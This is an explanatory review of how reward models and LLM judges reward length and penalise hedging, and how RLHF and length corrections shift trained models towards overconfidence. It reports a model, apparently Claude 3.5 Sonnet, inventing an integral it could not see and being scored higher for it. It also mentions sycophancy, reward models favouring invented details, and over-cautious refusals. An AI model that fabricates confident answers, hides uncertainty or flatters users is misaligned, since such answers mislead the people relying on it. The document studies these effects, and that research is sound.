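Admitting a limitation can lower a model's score even more. One WildBench user posted a link to a picture of an integral and asked for its value. GPT-4-Turbo replied that it couldn't view images and asked the user to type out the integral, and the judge gave it 3 out of 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet thanked the user for the image and then evaluated an integral it had probably made up, and the judge gave it 8. The judge apparently couldn't check the picture, so a confident but invented answer looked complete.

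In a yes-or-no check like EMBER's, an abstention gets no credit because it doesn't contain the reference answer. A wrong answer gets no credit either, so guessing when unsure can raise a model's score but never lower it. Zhou and colleagues' trivia game took off a point for each mistake, so under its scoring a model with a 20% chance of being right would do better to abstain.

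## What a reward model learns from divided raters

A reward model learns its standard from the ratings it is trained on, whereas a developer can change an LLM judge's standard by rewriting the prompt. Suppose 100 people compare the long plain and short plain answers about Singapore, and 60 prefer the long one. The other 40 people's influence depends on how the developer prepares the votes and how strongly training then pushes the language model towards high scores.

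### From votes to scores

For these two answers, with scores r, the Bradley–Terry formula is:

P(long preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_long − r_short)))

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and adding ten points to both changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. If p is the predicted probability that a rater prefers the long answer, 60 votes against 40 mean finding the p that maximizes

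60 × ln(p) + 40 × ln(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 0.6. Solving the first formula for the gap then gives

r_long − r_short = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.405

The 40 dissenting votes therefore still count, because they keep the gap small. With 90 votes for the long answer, the gap would be about 2.2.

If the developer first reduces the votes to the majority's label, the 40 votes disappear. Training then maximizes ln(p) alone, which keeps rising as p approaches 1. A gap of 2 gives a probability of 88% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. Every further increase fits the label slightly better, so the gap stops growing only because training ends or because the same reward model also has to fit other pairs.

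The effect is milder when a dataset has many similar pairs with a few raters each, because the minority sometimes wins by chance. If five raters judge each pair and each has a 60% chance of preferring the long answer, the majority prefers the long answer on 68% of pairs. The gap is then about 0.77, nearly twice the 0.405 that the individual votes would give.

Even with every vote included, a gap of 0.405 can't show whether 60 people always want the longer answer and 40 always want the shorter one, or whether all 100 are nearly indifferent and choose the longer one 60% of the time. It also leaves out how strongly people feel, since the standard formula counts "slightly better" and "much better" as the same vote. Scores on a scale keep some of that information, and the winner can change as a result:

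| Raters | Score for the long answer (0 to 4) | Score for the short answer (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 who slightly prefer the long answer | 3 | 2 |
| 40 who strongly prefer the short answer | 0 | 4 |
| Average of all 100 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

A reward model trained on choices would score the long answer higher here, and one trained to predict average scores would score the short one higher. The averages still don't show that the raters were divided, because 1.8 could also mean that nearly everyone found the long answer mediocre.

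### How training widens a small majority

When developers train a language model on these scores, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Without the penalty, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains, the best strategy is to give the top-scoring answer every time, however small its lead. With a penalty of strength β, the best strategy is

probability after training ∝ starting probability × exp(r / β)

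Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give the long and the short answer, and β is 0.1. The gap of 0.405 then makes the long answer exp(4.05), or about 58, times as likely as the short one. The model now gives the long answer about 98% of the time, although only 60% of raters preferred it.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, express the same result in terms of votes. For two answers, training raises each answer's share of the votes to the power 1/β. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes the exponent 10 to 100. The table shows how often the trained model would give the more popular answer if the two started out equally likely.

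| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The first row roughly matches the preference against hedges in the datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined. Raters in those datasets were almost evenly divided, but with a weak enough penalty a model could still learn to leave out nearly every hedge.

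The example assumes only two possible answers, a reward model that has learned the gap exactly, and training that reaches the optimum. A real language model can produce a vast number of answers, and its training may stop well short of the optimum. The result also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

The starting model also matters. If it gives the short answer 99% of the time, then with the same gap and β = 0.1, the trained model still gives the short answer 63% of the time, even though most raters prefer the long one. With β = 1, the figure is 98.5%. The stronger penalty therefore reproduces the raters' split only if the starting model was evenly divided. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which an answer that starts with zero probability can never appear,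 however many raters like it.

A trait can also spread without having a higher average score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that stronger optimization makes a trait more common if it is overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring answers. Suppose that short answers all score 0.2, while half of the long ones score 1 and the other half −1. Short answers have the higher average, 0.2 against 0. But if the starting model gives long and short answers equally often and β = 0.1, training makes over 99.9% of answers long, because the best long answers score higher than every short one.

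The same paper analyses *best-of-N* selection, which involves no further training. The model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. In the Singapore example, the reward model picks the long answer unless all N answers are short, so with six answers it picks the long one 98.4% of the time. The size of the gap between the scores is irrelevant because only their order affects the choice. Keeping the 40 dissenting votes would therefore make no difference unless it changed which answer scored higher.

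Whether this is a problem depends on why raters disagreed. If 40 of the 100 raters clicked the wrong button, a model that gives the long answer 98% of the time is closer to what people want than one that gives it 60% of the time. Slocum and colleagues accept this, and suggest that giving extra weight to the majority can filter out some of the noise. They trained models on a well-known dataset of helpful and harmless answers in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, much of which researchers attribute to random noise. But if the 40 raters consistently prefer short answers, the 98% model will rarely give them one.

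### Scores on pairs that divide raters

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models score two answers closer together when people disagree about which is better. They trained models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with majority labels and once with every rater's vote. For each test pair, they used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the gap between the two scores into the probability that the higher-scoring answer would win. A probability of 50% means the reward model gave both answers the same score.

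| Human ratings of the pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverged | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Diverged, with strong preferences on each side | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

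On MultiPref, the reward models were about as confident on divided pairs as on pairs where raters agreed. On HelpSteer2, they were only slightly less confident on divided pairs. Training on every vote lowered their confidence on all pairs, including those where raters agreed, so it did little to help identify the divided ones. The lower confidence would not prevent amplification. With β = 0.1 and an even start, a 66.3% preference for one answer would still become 99.9%.

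Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap could identify strongly divided pairs. They measured how often a randomly chosen divided pair had a smaller gap than a pair that wasn't divided. For the reward models that give each answer a single score, this happened between 43.8% and 48.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With only about 70 strongly divided pairs in each test set, these results are too close to 50% to show that the models do worse than guessing, but they don't support using a small gap as a sign of disagreement.

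Even if a reward model learned every split perfectly, a small gap between its scores for two answers, like a judge's tie, could mean either that raters were evenly divided or that they were indifferent. In Zhang and colleagues' models, the gaps were smaller for ties than for divided pairs, so a developer who filtered out pairs with small gaps would mostly remove those that raters had not disagreed about.

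Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, and by that measure they have no reason to keep the minority's votes. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels correctly predicted 66.3% of individual raters' choices, compared with 64.8% for the model trained on all votes. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 68.3% and 67.8%.

### Length in reward model scores

These tests cover disagreements of every kind, so to isolate length, researchers rewrite an answer and compare the two versions' scores. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o exaggerate one trait at a time, including length and vagueness, and compared models' choices with the majority vote of three people. The models, which included both reward models and LLM judges, favoured the longer version in 60.1% of cases. Across the five traits tested, a strong reward model tended to prefer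 answers with more of the trait (average correlation +0.36), while people slightly preferred answers with less (−0.12).

The human preference in this comparison is a majority vote of three people, so a model that "conflicts" with it may still agree with one of them. The longer versions may also contain more than padding. In the paper's sample, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise, and the long one adds a recommended daily duration and mentions a stress hormone. Some of the 60.1% could therefore reflect a preference for detail.

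Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a major reward model leaderboard. For each school mathematics problem, they collected a wrong solution and a correct one of similar length, then had a language model expand the correct one from an average of 171 words to 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution higher than the wrong one.

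| Reward model | Correct solution as first written | Correct solution expanded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were similar in length, and mostly chose the longer one when they weren't. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was long, often choosing a concise wrong one instead. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the makers of these models had selected training data to remove the preference for length. However, Llama-3.1-8B wrote the expanded solutions, and such a small model may have added mistakes or clumsy passages, so length may not be the only cause of the drop.

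The newer models don't penalize length everywhere. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark with varied prompts, all five models tended to score longer answers higher, with correlations from 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B to 0.61 for DeBERTa. Some of this probably comes from differences between prompts, since answers to prompts that call for length may also score higher. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value. A reward model's length weight can therefore depend on the type of question and on which answers it compares, as people's length weights did in PRISM.

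In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) also found that length by itself had little effect in reward models trained on the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and that combinations of features mattered more. A developer who looks only at the overall link between length and score could miss a strong preference that appears for some prompts and reverses for others.

### Hedges and stated confidence

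The first tests of how reward models treat uncertainty date from 2024. Zhou and colleagues gave a DeBERTa reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and hedged openings −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89 gap between plain and hedged openings would mean that raters choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, but the raters in the model's training data had been almost evenly split.

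The probe probably exaggerates the effect, because raters don't normally see an answer that stops after three words. Strengtheners also scored well below plain openings, so the model wasn't simply rewarding confidence. Fein and colleagues later tested the same reward model on complete answers and found a much smaller penalty for hedging.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how reward models respond to stated confidence. The prompt explained a confidence scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. When two copies of an answer differed only in this number, reward models consistently scored the copy with the higher number higher, whether the answer was good or bad. When a good answer had a low number and a bad one had a high number, the models chose the bad answer far more often than they did without the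 numbers.

Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets rarely contain such numbers, so the reward models probably carried over a preference from other kinds of wording. A developer therefore can't find every preference of this kind by checking what raters compared.

For the 2026 audit, Fein and colleagues used mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning questions with fixed answers. They compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and measured how much less often a reward model chose the correct answer over a wrong one when the correct answer was hedged. They also compared hedged and plain versions of the same wrong answer. The ranges in the table cover four sets of questions.

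| Reward model | Loss of accuracy when the correct answer is hedged | Hedged wrong answer beats the plain version |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 9.4 points | 27–39% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | 2–10% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 3–24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 6–63% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 1–10% |

All four newer models penalized hedging more than DeBERTa did. Skywork-Llama-8B led the leaderboard at the time, but on mathematics questions it scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one 73.5% of the time. The hedge's seven extra words are unlikely to explain the penalty, since DeBERTa also penalized the hedge even though it tends to score longer answers higher.

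The penalty for hedging a correct answer also depended little on whether the reward model recognized the answer as correct. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version higher at least 93% of the time when it recognized the answer as correct, and at least 87% of the time when it didn't. On one set of questions, however, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the hedged version higher for most of the correct answers it failed to recognize.

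Results for stated confidence were more mixed. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each correct answer and recorded which version scored best. In the better reward models, the top-scoring version stated somewhat higher confidence when the model could pick out the correct answer. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B and zero for DeBERTa. Some newer reward models therefore match stated confidence to correctness to a limited extent, even though they penalize a verbal hedge almost regardless of whether the answer is correct.

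Fein and colleagues assume that a plain correct answer should always score at least as high as a hedged one. This is reasonable when a question has one settled answer, but not for the Singapore question without a date. The audit can't show whether reward models treat such questions differently.

Reward models may reward vagueness while penalizing expressed uncertainty. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, they favoured vague answers much more often than people did. A vague answer makes many broad claims that are hard to prove wrong, without indicating that anything is in doubt. A language model that learned from both tendencies could become less specific without expressing more uncertainty.

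### From the reward model to the trained model

A language model trained with a reward model may not pick up the reward model's preferences. Fein and colleagues didn't examine language models trained this way, and they note that the starting model, the training algorithm and the way developers sample answers may all affect the outcome.

In older work on the language models themselves, Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from different stages of training. Before RLHF, the models used more hedges than strengtheners, and afterwards the pattern reversed. For GPT-3, they could compare a version trained on example answers with one that had also gone through RLHF. For Llama 2, the two steps were combined, so the Llama 2 comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward model.

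Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. The ratings were spread across the scale before preference training and clustered near the top afterwards. The researchers then trained language models with two reward models, an ordinary one and one adjusted to favour high stated confidence only on better answers. The adjusted one produced better-calibrated language models. Because the prompts were the same for both, this is good evidence that a reward model's preference for confidence can pass into the language model. The experiment tested numerical ratings in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the effect could differ for verbal hedges or in much larger models.

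Other experiments support the prediction that training suppresses less popular answers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* reports that minority preferences disappeared in tests with two small models. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, it kept using the same name in stories about a doctor. Neither result concerns length or hedging. To test the Singapore calculation, researchers would need to train a model on the preferences of raters who split 60/40 over length, then count how often it writes the longer answer. None of these experiments did that, so the 98% is still only a prediction from the formula.

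## Correcting for length, and the effect on expressed confidence

Developers can correct for a preference for long answers by adjusting benchmark scores after a judge has graded the answers, which changes a model's rank but not what it writes. They can also adjust the reward during training, which does change what the model writes. Both corrections require someone to decide how much credit length deserves, and raters disagree about that.

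### Removing length by regression

AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena both gained a correction based on regression in 2024. In simplified form, it splits the outcome of each comparison between models A and B into two parts:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + w × (difference in length)

The regression estimates w from all the comparisons. Setting the length difference to zero then gives the win rate A would have if both models wrote equally long answers. Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.405, and its extra length adds 0.3 to that figure. The remaining 0.105 corresponds to a win rate of 52.6%.

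AlpacaEval's length correction also adjusts for the difficulty of each prompt. Chatbot Arena's correction, called style control, adjusts for headings, lists and bold text as well as length. Neither includes a term for hedging.

Because w is estimated from the comparisons themselves, the correction removes about as much credit as raters gave for length on average. But the regression doesn't identify why longer answers won, so if they won because they were more complete, the correction also removes some of the credit for completeness. It also uses one value of w for everyone, although length weights in PRISM varied widely from person to person. The corrected ranking suits readers who are indifferent to length, but many readers prefer longer or shorter answers.

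Correcting for length can also increase the effect of a judge's dislike of hedging. The short hedged answer about Singapore is 12 words longer than the short plain one. Suppose a judge adds 0.1 points for each extra word and subtracts 1 point for a hedge. The hedged answer then leads by 0.2 points. After a full correction for length, it trails by 1 point because the credit for extra words no longer offsets the penalty for hedging.

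### A fixed charge per character

HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's benchmark of 525 conversations between clinicians and a chatbot, uses a simpler rule. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, and a longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria. The benchmark therefore charges for length:

s_len = s − c(ℓ − 2000)

Here s is the rubric score, with 1 for full marks, ℓ is the length of the answer in characters, and c is 0.0000294. On a 100-point scale, an answer loses 2.94 points for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000, and answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate.

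Deducting points for length can change which model ranks first. The scores below are for two models answering without extended reasoning, graded by GPT-5-mini. The lengths are calculated from the size of each deduction.

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Score before adjustment | 67.94 | 62.36 |
| Average length | about 5,460 characters | about 3,120 characters |
| Deduction | 10.18 | 3.28 |
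| Score after adjustment | 57.76 | 59.08 |

Claude leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 5.58 points before the length adjustment and trails it by 1.32 after. The two models would tie if the penalty were about 2.38 points per 1,000 characters. Claude would therefore still rank first for a clinician who would give up 2 points of quality to avoid reading another 1,000 characters, but GPT-5.6 Sol would rank first for one who would give up 3 points.

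The 2,000-character reference point doesn't affect this order, since moving it to 4,000 would add 5.88 points to both scores. It does affect how good each score looks on its own and which answers earn a bonus. For example, a blank answer that meets no criteria gets 5.88 points.

For HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult health conversations, OpenAI uses a rate of 0.0000784, nearly three times as high. Before adjustment, the same two models were almost level, with 38.29 for Claude and 38.59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. After adjustment, they scored 31.97 and 41.21. A thousand characters take about as long to read in either benchmark, so the two rates can't both reflect reading time. A reader who cares mainly about time has no particular reason to accept either rate.

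The rule also penalizes expressions of uncertainty for the length they add. A 100-character caveat loses 0.29 points on HealthBench Professional, so adding it raises the score only if the rubric awards more than that. If no criterion covers the caveat, adding it always lowers the score, however useful a reader would find it.

*InclusionMed* (2026), an index of 22 models on five medical benchmarks, adopted the length-adjusted score. It adjusts each of a model's 4,200 graded answers before averaging, and limits only the final average to the 0–100 range. The total deduction therefore depends only on the model's average length. A model that always writes 4,000 characters loses as many points as one that writes 1,000 for simple questions and 7,000 for an equal number of hard ones, although the second model's answers may suit readers better.

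HealthBench Professional makes up a fifth of the *InclusionMed* index, in which the top three models scored 49.1, 48.9 and 48.9. The top model's 0.2-point lead equals 1 point on HealthBench Professional, or about 340 characters of average answer length, so one short paragraph per answer could decide which model ranks first.

### Changing the reward

The simplest correction during training is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. Other methods are meant to remove the preference for longer answers from the reward model. ODIN, a disentangled reward model from 2024, learns two scores together, one that follows length and one for everything else. The developer then discards the length score and trains the language model on the other.

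Fein and colleagues instead edit a finished reward model. They average its internal activations over long correct solutions and over concise correct ones, and take the difference as a "length direction". They then remove that direction from each answer's activations before the reward model scores it. In their mathematics test, this narrowed the gap between how the reward models treated long and concise correct solutions. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

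Fein and colleagues also removed a direction for hedging, which they calculated from hedged and plain versions of the same answers. This made all five reward models penalize hedged answers less and left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%. The edited models still preferred the plain version when they could pick out the correct answer and the hedged version when they couldn't. A developer can therefore correct for hedging separately from length, at least in the reward model. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with the edited rewards.

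One objection to all these methods is that raters sometimes want longer answers. A fixed penalty lowers an answer's score as much for padding as for the steps of a procedure that the user asked to see in full. In PRISM, people rewarded length more when their prompt was long or the topic controversial, so a penalty that suits one prompt can be too strong for another. Fein and colleagues cite Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) for the related point that methods for removing length bias often overcorrect and produce models that perform worse.

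In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to find out why a correction lowered quality. The developer trains with the correction at several partial strengths and measures quality each time. If a weaker correction gives better results than none, the full correction was too strong. If every strength makes the answers worse, the correction has removed something useful along with the padding.

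### A length penalty that raised stated confidence

A reward model may favour several traits that tend to occur together, such as length, confidence and agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues are mainly concerned that if a developer removes the reward for one trait, training can reinforce the others more strongly. They call this *reward bias substitution*.

To test it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, using Skywork-Llama-8B to score its answers. This reward model had penalized hedges heavily in the audit by Fein and colleagues. The training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. Here each group had four answers, with a limit of 256 tokens per answer. The reward was:

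reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ = 8, an extra 100 tokens lowers the score by 8 points. The researchers trained four models at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8, using a different random seed for each model and training each for 600 steps.

They then tested the models on questions outside the training data. For general knowledge, they used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, and 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, which the model had to answer in its own words. For each trivia question, the model also stated the probability that its answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the answers with the reference answers.

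| | Before this training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The last row gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

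The penalty shortened answers as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy did not change. But at λ = 8 the models were less accurate on trivia, stated higher confidence, and were worse at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. Training without a penalty had left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused these changes. At λ = 4 the changes were in the same direction but were at or near the limit of what four seeds can detect.

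Most of the growth in overconfidence came from lower accuracy. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, stated confidence rose by 4 percentage points while accuracy fell by 15. The drop in accuracy is also estimated less precisely than the rise in confidence. The 95% interval for accuracy is 29% to 52% at λ = 8, compared with 53% to 58% without the penalty.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to the reward model giving confident answers higher scores. Hedges add words, so a length penalty also discourages them. In the Singapore example, the 12 extra words in the short hedged answer are roughly 16 tokens, which would lower its score by about 1.3 points at λ = 8, in addition to any reduction by the reward model for the doubt itself.

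The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, because the researchers measured stated probabilities and did not count hedges in the models' ordinary prose. They propose comparing answers of equal length to the same prompt to see whether the reward rises with stated confidence. The explanation also doesn't explain why the models got more trivia questions wrong, since dropping "I think" from an answer doesn't make it false.

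Abstentions might also explain the drop, since they count as wrong on TriviaQA and a model under pressure to be brief might abstain more. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether this happened. They consider this explanation unlikely, partly because rescaling the confidence values could not remove the loss of accuracy and partly because the grader compared answers with a reference, but neither argument rules it out.

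### Why a fixed test set misses the shift

The side effects of correcting a reward model appear in the new answers a language model learns to write when trained with it. Developers usually check the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers written before the correction, so they can miss these effects. On that set, they might find that reward no longer rises with length and that the reward model still picks the better answer as often as before.

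Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on the fixed set alone can reliably separate a successful correction from a harmful one. A simplified version of the proof shows why. Suppose that a reward is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, each measured on a standard scale, and that a correction removes length. If these traits follow a bell curve in the starting model's answers, training with the same β (the penalty for moving away from that model) gives:

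change in average confidence = −(covariance of length and confidence) / β

change in average quality = −(covariance of length and quality) / β

The covariances, which are positive when two traits rise together and negative when one rises as the other falls, are those in the starting model's own answers. With β = 1, four starting models could give these results:

| Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
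|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the first case, the correction succeeds. In the second, it improves quality but makes the model sound surer. In the third, it causes a harmful substitution, and in the fourth, it overcorrects, lowering quality without affecting confidence. The reward model, the correction and the fixed test set are the same in all four cases, so every score on that set is the same too. Adding more answers or traits to the set doesn't distinguish the cases, and neither would knowing the true quality of every answer in it.

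The proof assumes that the starting model didn't write the test answers. If it did, and the developer knows β, the developer can reweight the answers to estimate what training will do. This works poorly when training leads to answers that the starting model rarely gives.

Fixed test sets are still somewhat useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models. Each model's accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, predicted fairly well the quality of the answers it selected (rank correlation 0.75) and of the answers from models trained with it (0.61). But a test set that predicts overall quality fairly well can still miss a change in one trait.

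Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena avoid part of the problem because they score answers the trained model writes. Their scores could reflect a loss of quality like the one on TriviaQA if judges or voters noticed the errors. But they don't show whether the model has become more confident.

### Published corrections under a second test

Lamparth and colleagues also retested a correction that Huang and colleagues published in 2025. The correction fits a smooth curve to the relation between length and reward across many answers, then subtracts the curve from the rewards. It seemed to work very well on AlpacaEval prompts, where it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037.

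That figure pools answers to different prompts, but a reward model picking the best of several answers only compares answers to the same prompt. The researchers therefore generated 64 answers per prompt, calculated the correlation within each set, and compared the answers chosen with and without the correction. A win rate below 50% means the corrected reward model chose worse answers, according to length-controlled AlpacaEval.

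| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Win rate of corrected choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

For three of the reward models, the correction turned a preference for longer answers into one for shorter answers. It had small effects on AlpacaEval quality, some positive and some negative. On school mathematics, it lowered the accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices from 71.5% to 67.9%.

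Removing the length direction did better on AlpacaEval, with win rates above 50% for four of the five reward models, but the win rate for AllenAI-Llama-8B was 46.2%. Lamparth and Fein co-wrote both papers, so this comparison is not independent. They also ran the rival method at one standard strength, without tuning it for each reward model.

### What developers should measure

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction by its effect on the answers. A developer can use the corrected reward model to pick the best of many answers, or to train a language model briefly, and then compare the results with those from the uncorrected reward model. The comparison should cover at least quality, length, confidence and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them.

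Sycophancy also varies with length. The researchers examined 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a personal dispute. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore favour sycophantic answers, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

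They also advise developers to repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families, since the same correction can help one and harm another. Developers should also report the spread of reward scores before and after the correction, because the scale of the scores affects training even when the ranking of answers stays the same.

Few developers report such measurements. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases like these, and none provided enough evidence to show that the correction had removed a bias rather than shifted it to another trait. Twelve reported better answers after the correction but did not measure the other traits that matter. None measured the trained model's confidence. Even a developer who follows all the advice can rule out substitution only among the traits on the list.

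### How far one small model supports the claim

The GRPO experiment shows that a length penalty can make a model less accurate and more overconfident, but not how often this happens. The researchers trained one model with 3 billion parameters, on one set of prompts and with one reward model. They adjusted only a small set of added weights, and the answers were short to begin with. A larger model might shorten its answers in other ways, such as cutting repetition, before it became less accurate or expressed less doubt.

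The choice of reward model probably matters as well. This one strongly penalised hedges, so training could still increase the reward by removing them when longer answers no longer helped. A reward model that tolerated hedges might give a different result. Training could also have exploited traits other than confidence. An independent audit that Lamparth and colleagues cite found that the same reward model favoured invented supporting details and even triple spaces between words, both of which an LLM judge disfavoured.

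Other work suggests that the side effect can take a different form. Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model. According to Lamparth and colleagues, quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was over-cautious refusals. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but did not compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused them. Refusing is also a way to be brief, but it affects a reader very differently from a confident wrong answer.

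## Rating schemes that state the standard in advance

A project can decide before rating begins what counts as too long or too unsure, and have every rater apply that standard. Raters may still misread an answer, but they no longer have to decide for themselves how much detail or doubt is right. With length corrections, by contrast, developers adjust for length after raters have judged the answers by their own standards.

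### Surveying opinions or applying a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two aims for a labelling project. In *descriptive* annotation, people give their own views, so the labels work like a survey and disagreement is part of the result. In *prescriptive* annotation, people apply the one view set out in the project's guidelines, so disagreement means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear.

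Röttger and colleagues argue that a project should openly choose either to survey raters' opinions or to have raters apply a consistent rule, because labels collected without a clear aim serve neither purpose. A developer who asks "Which answer is better?" and keeps only the majority's choice has this problem.

To show the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

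| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not raise agreement. Annotators who had only this definition seem to have used their own judgement, and they split on much the same posts as the group that gave personal views. "Avoid unnecessary verbosity" is an equally brief instruction, so raters who read it probably still decide for themselves what is unnecessary. The experiment was about hate speech, though, and detailed guidelines on length might raise agreement less. People can also apply a bad rule consistently, so a high kappa does not show that the rule is good.

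### Separate scales for separate traits

HelpSteer2 separates length from quality by rating verbosity on its own scale. Suppose two raters both give the long plain answer about Singapore a 3 for verbosity, but one gives it a 4 for helpfulness and the other a 2. A developer with only the helpfulness scores would see a two-point disagreement. With the verbosity scores, the developer can also see that both raters judged the answer equally verbose, so they may differ only in how much they like that length.

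Scoring length on a separate scale doesn't stop raters from also counting it under helpfulness. HelpSteer2 has no scale for expressed uncertainty, so a rater who dislikes a hedge can record that dislike only by lowering another score, such as helpfulness.

The clinical study *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, August 2026) analysed 26,804 choices between answers from 13 language models. More than 736 clinicians made these choices without knowing which model had written which answer. They also scored answers separately on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, from −2 to +2, with negative scores for clinically unsafe or misleading content.

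For 5,168 comparisons, the researchers could check a clinician's choice against the same clinician's scores. The table is calculated from the rates they report.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored lower | Same score | Chosen answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
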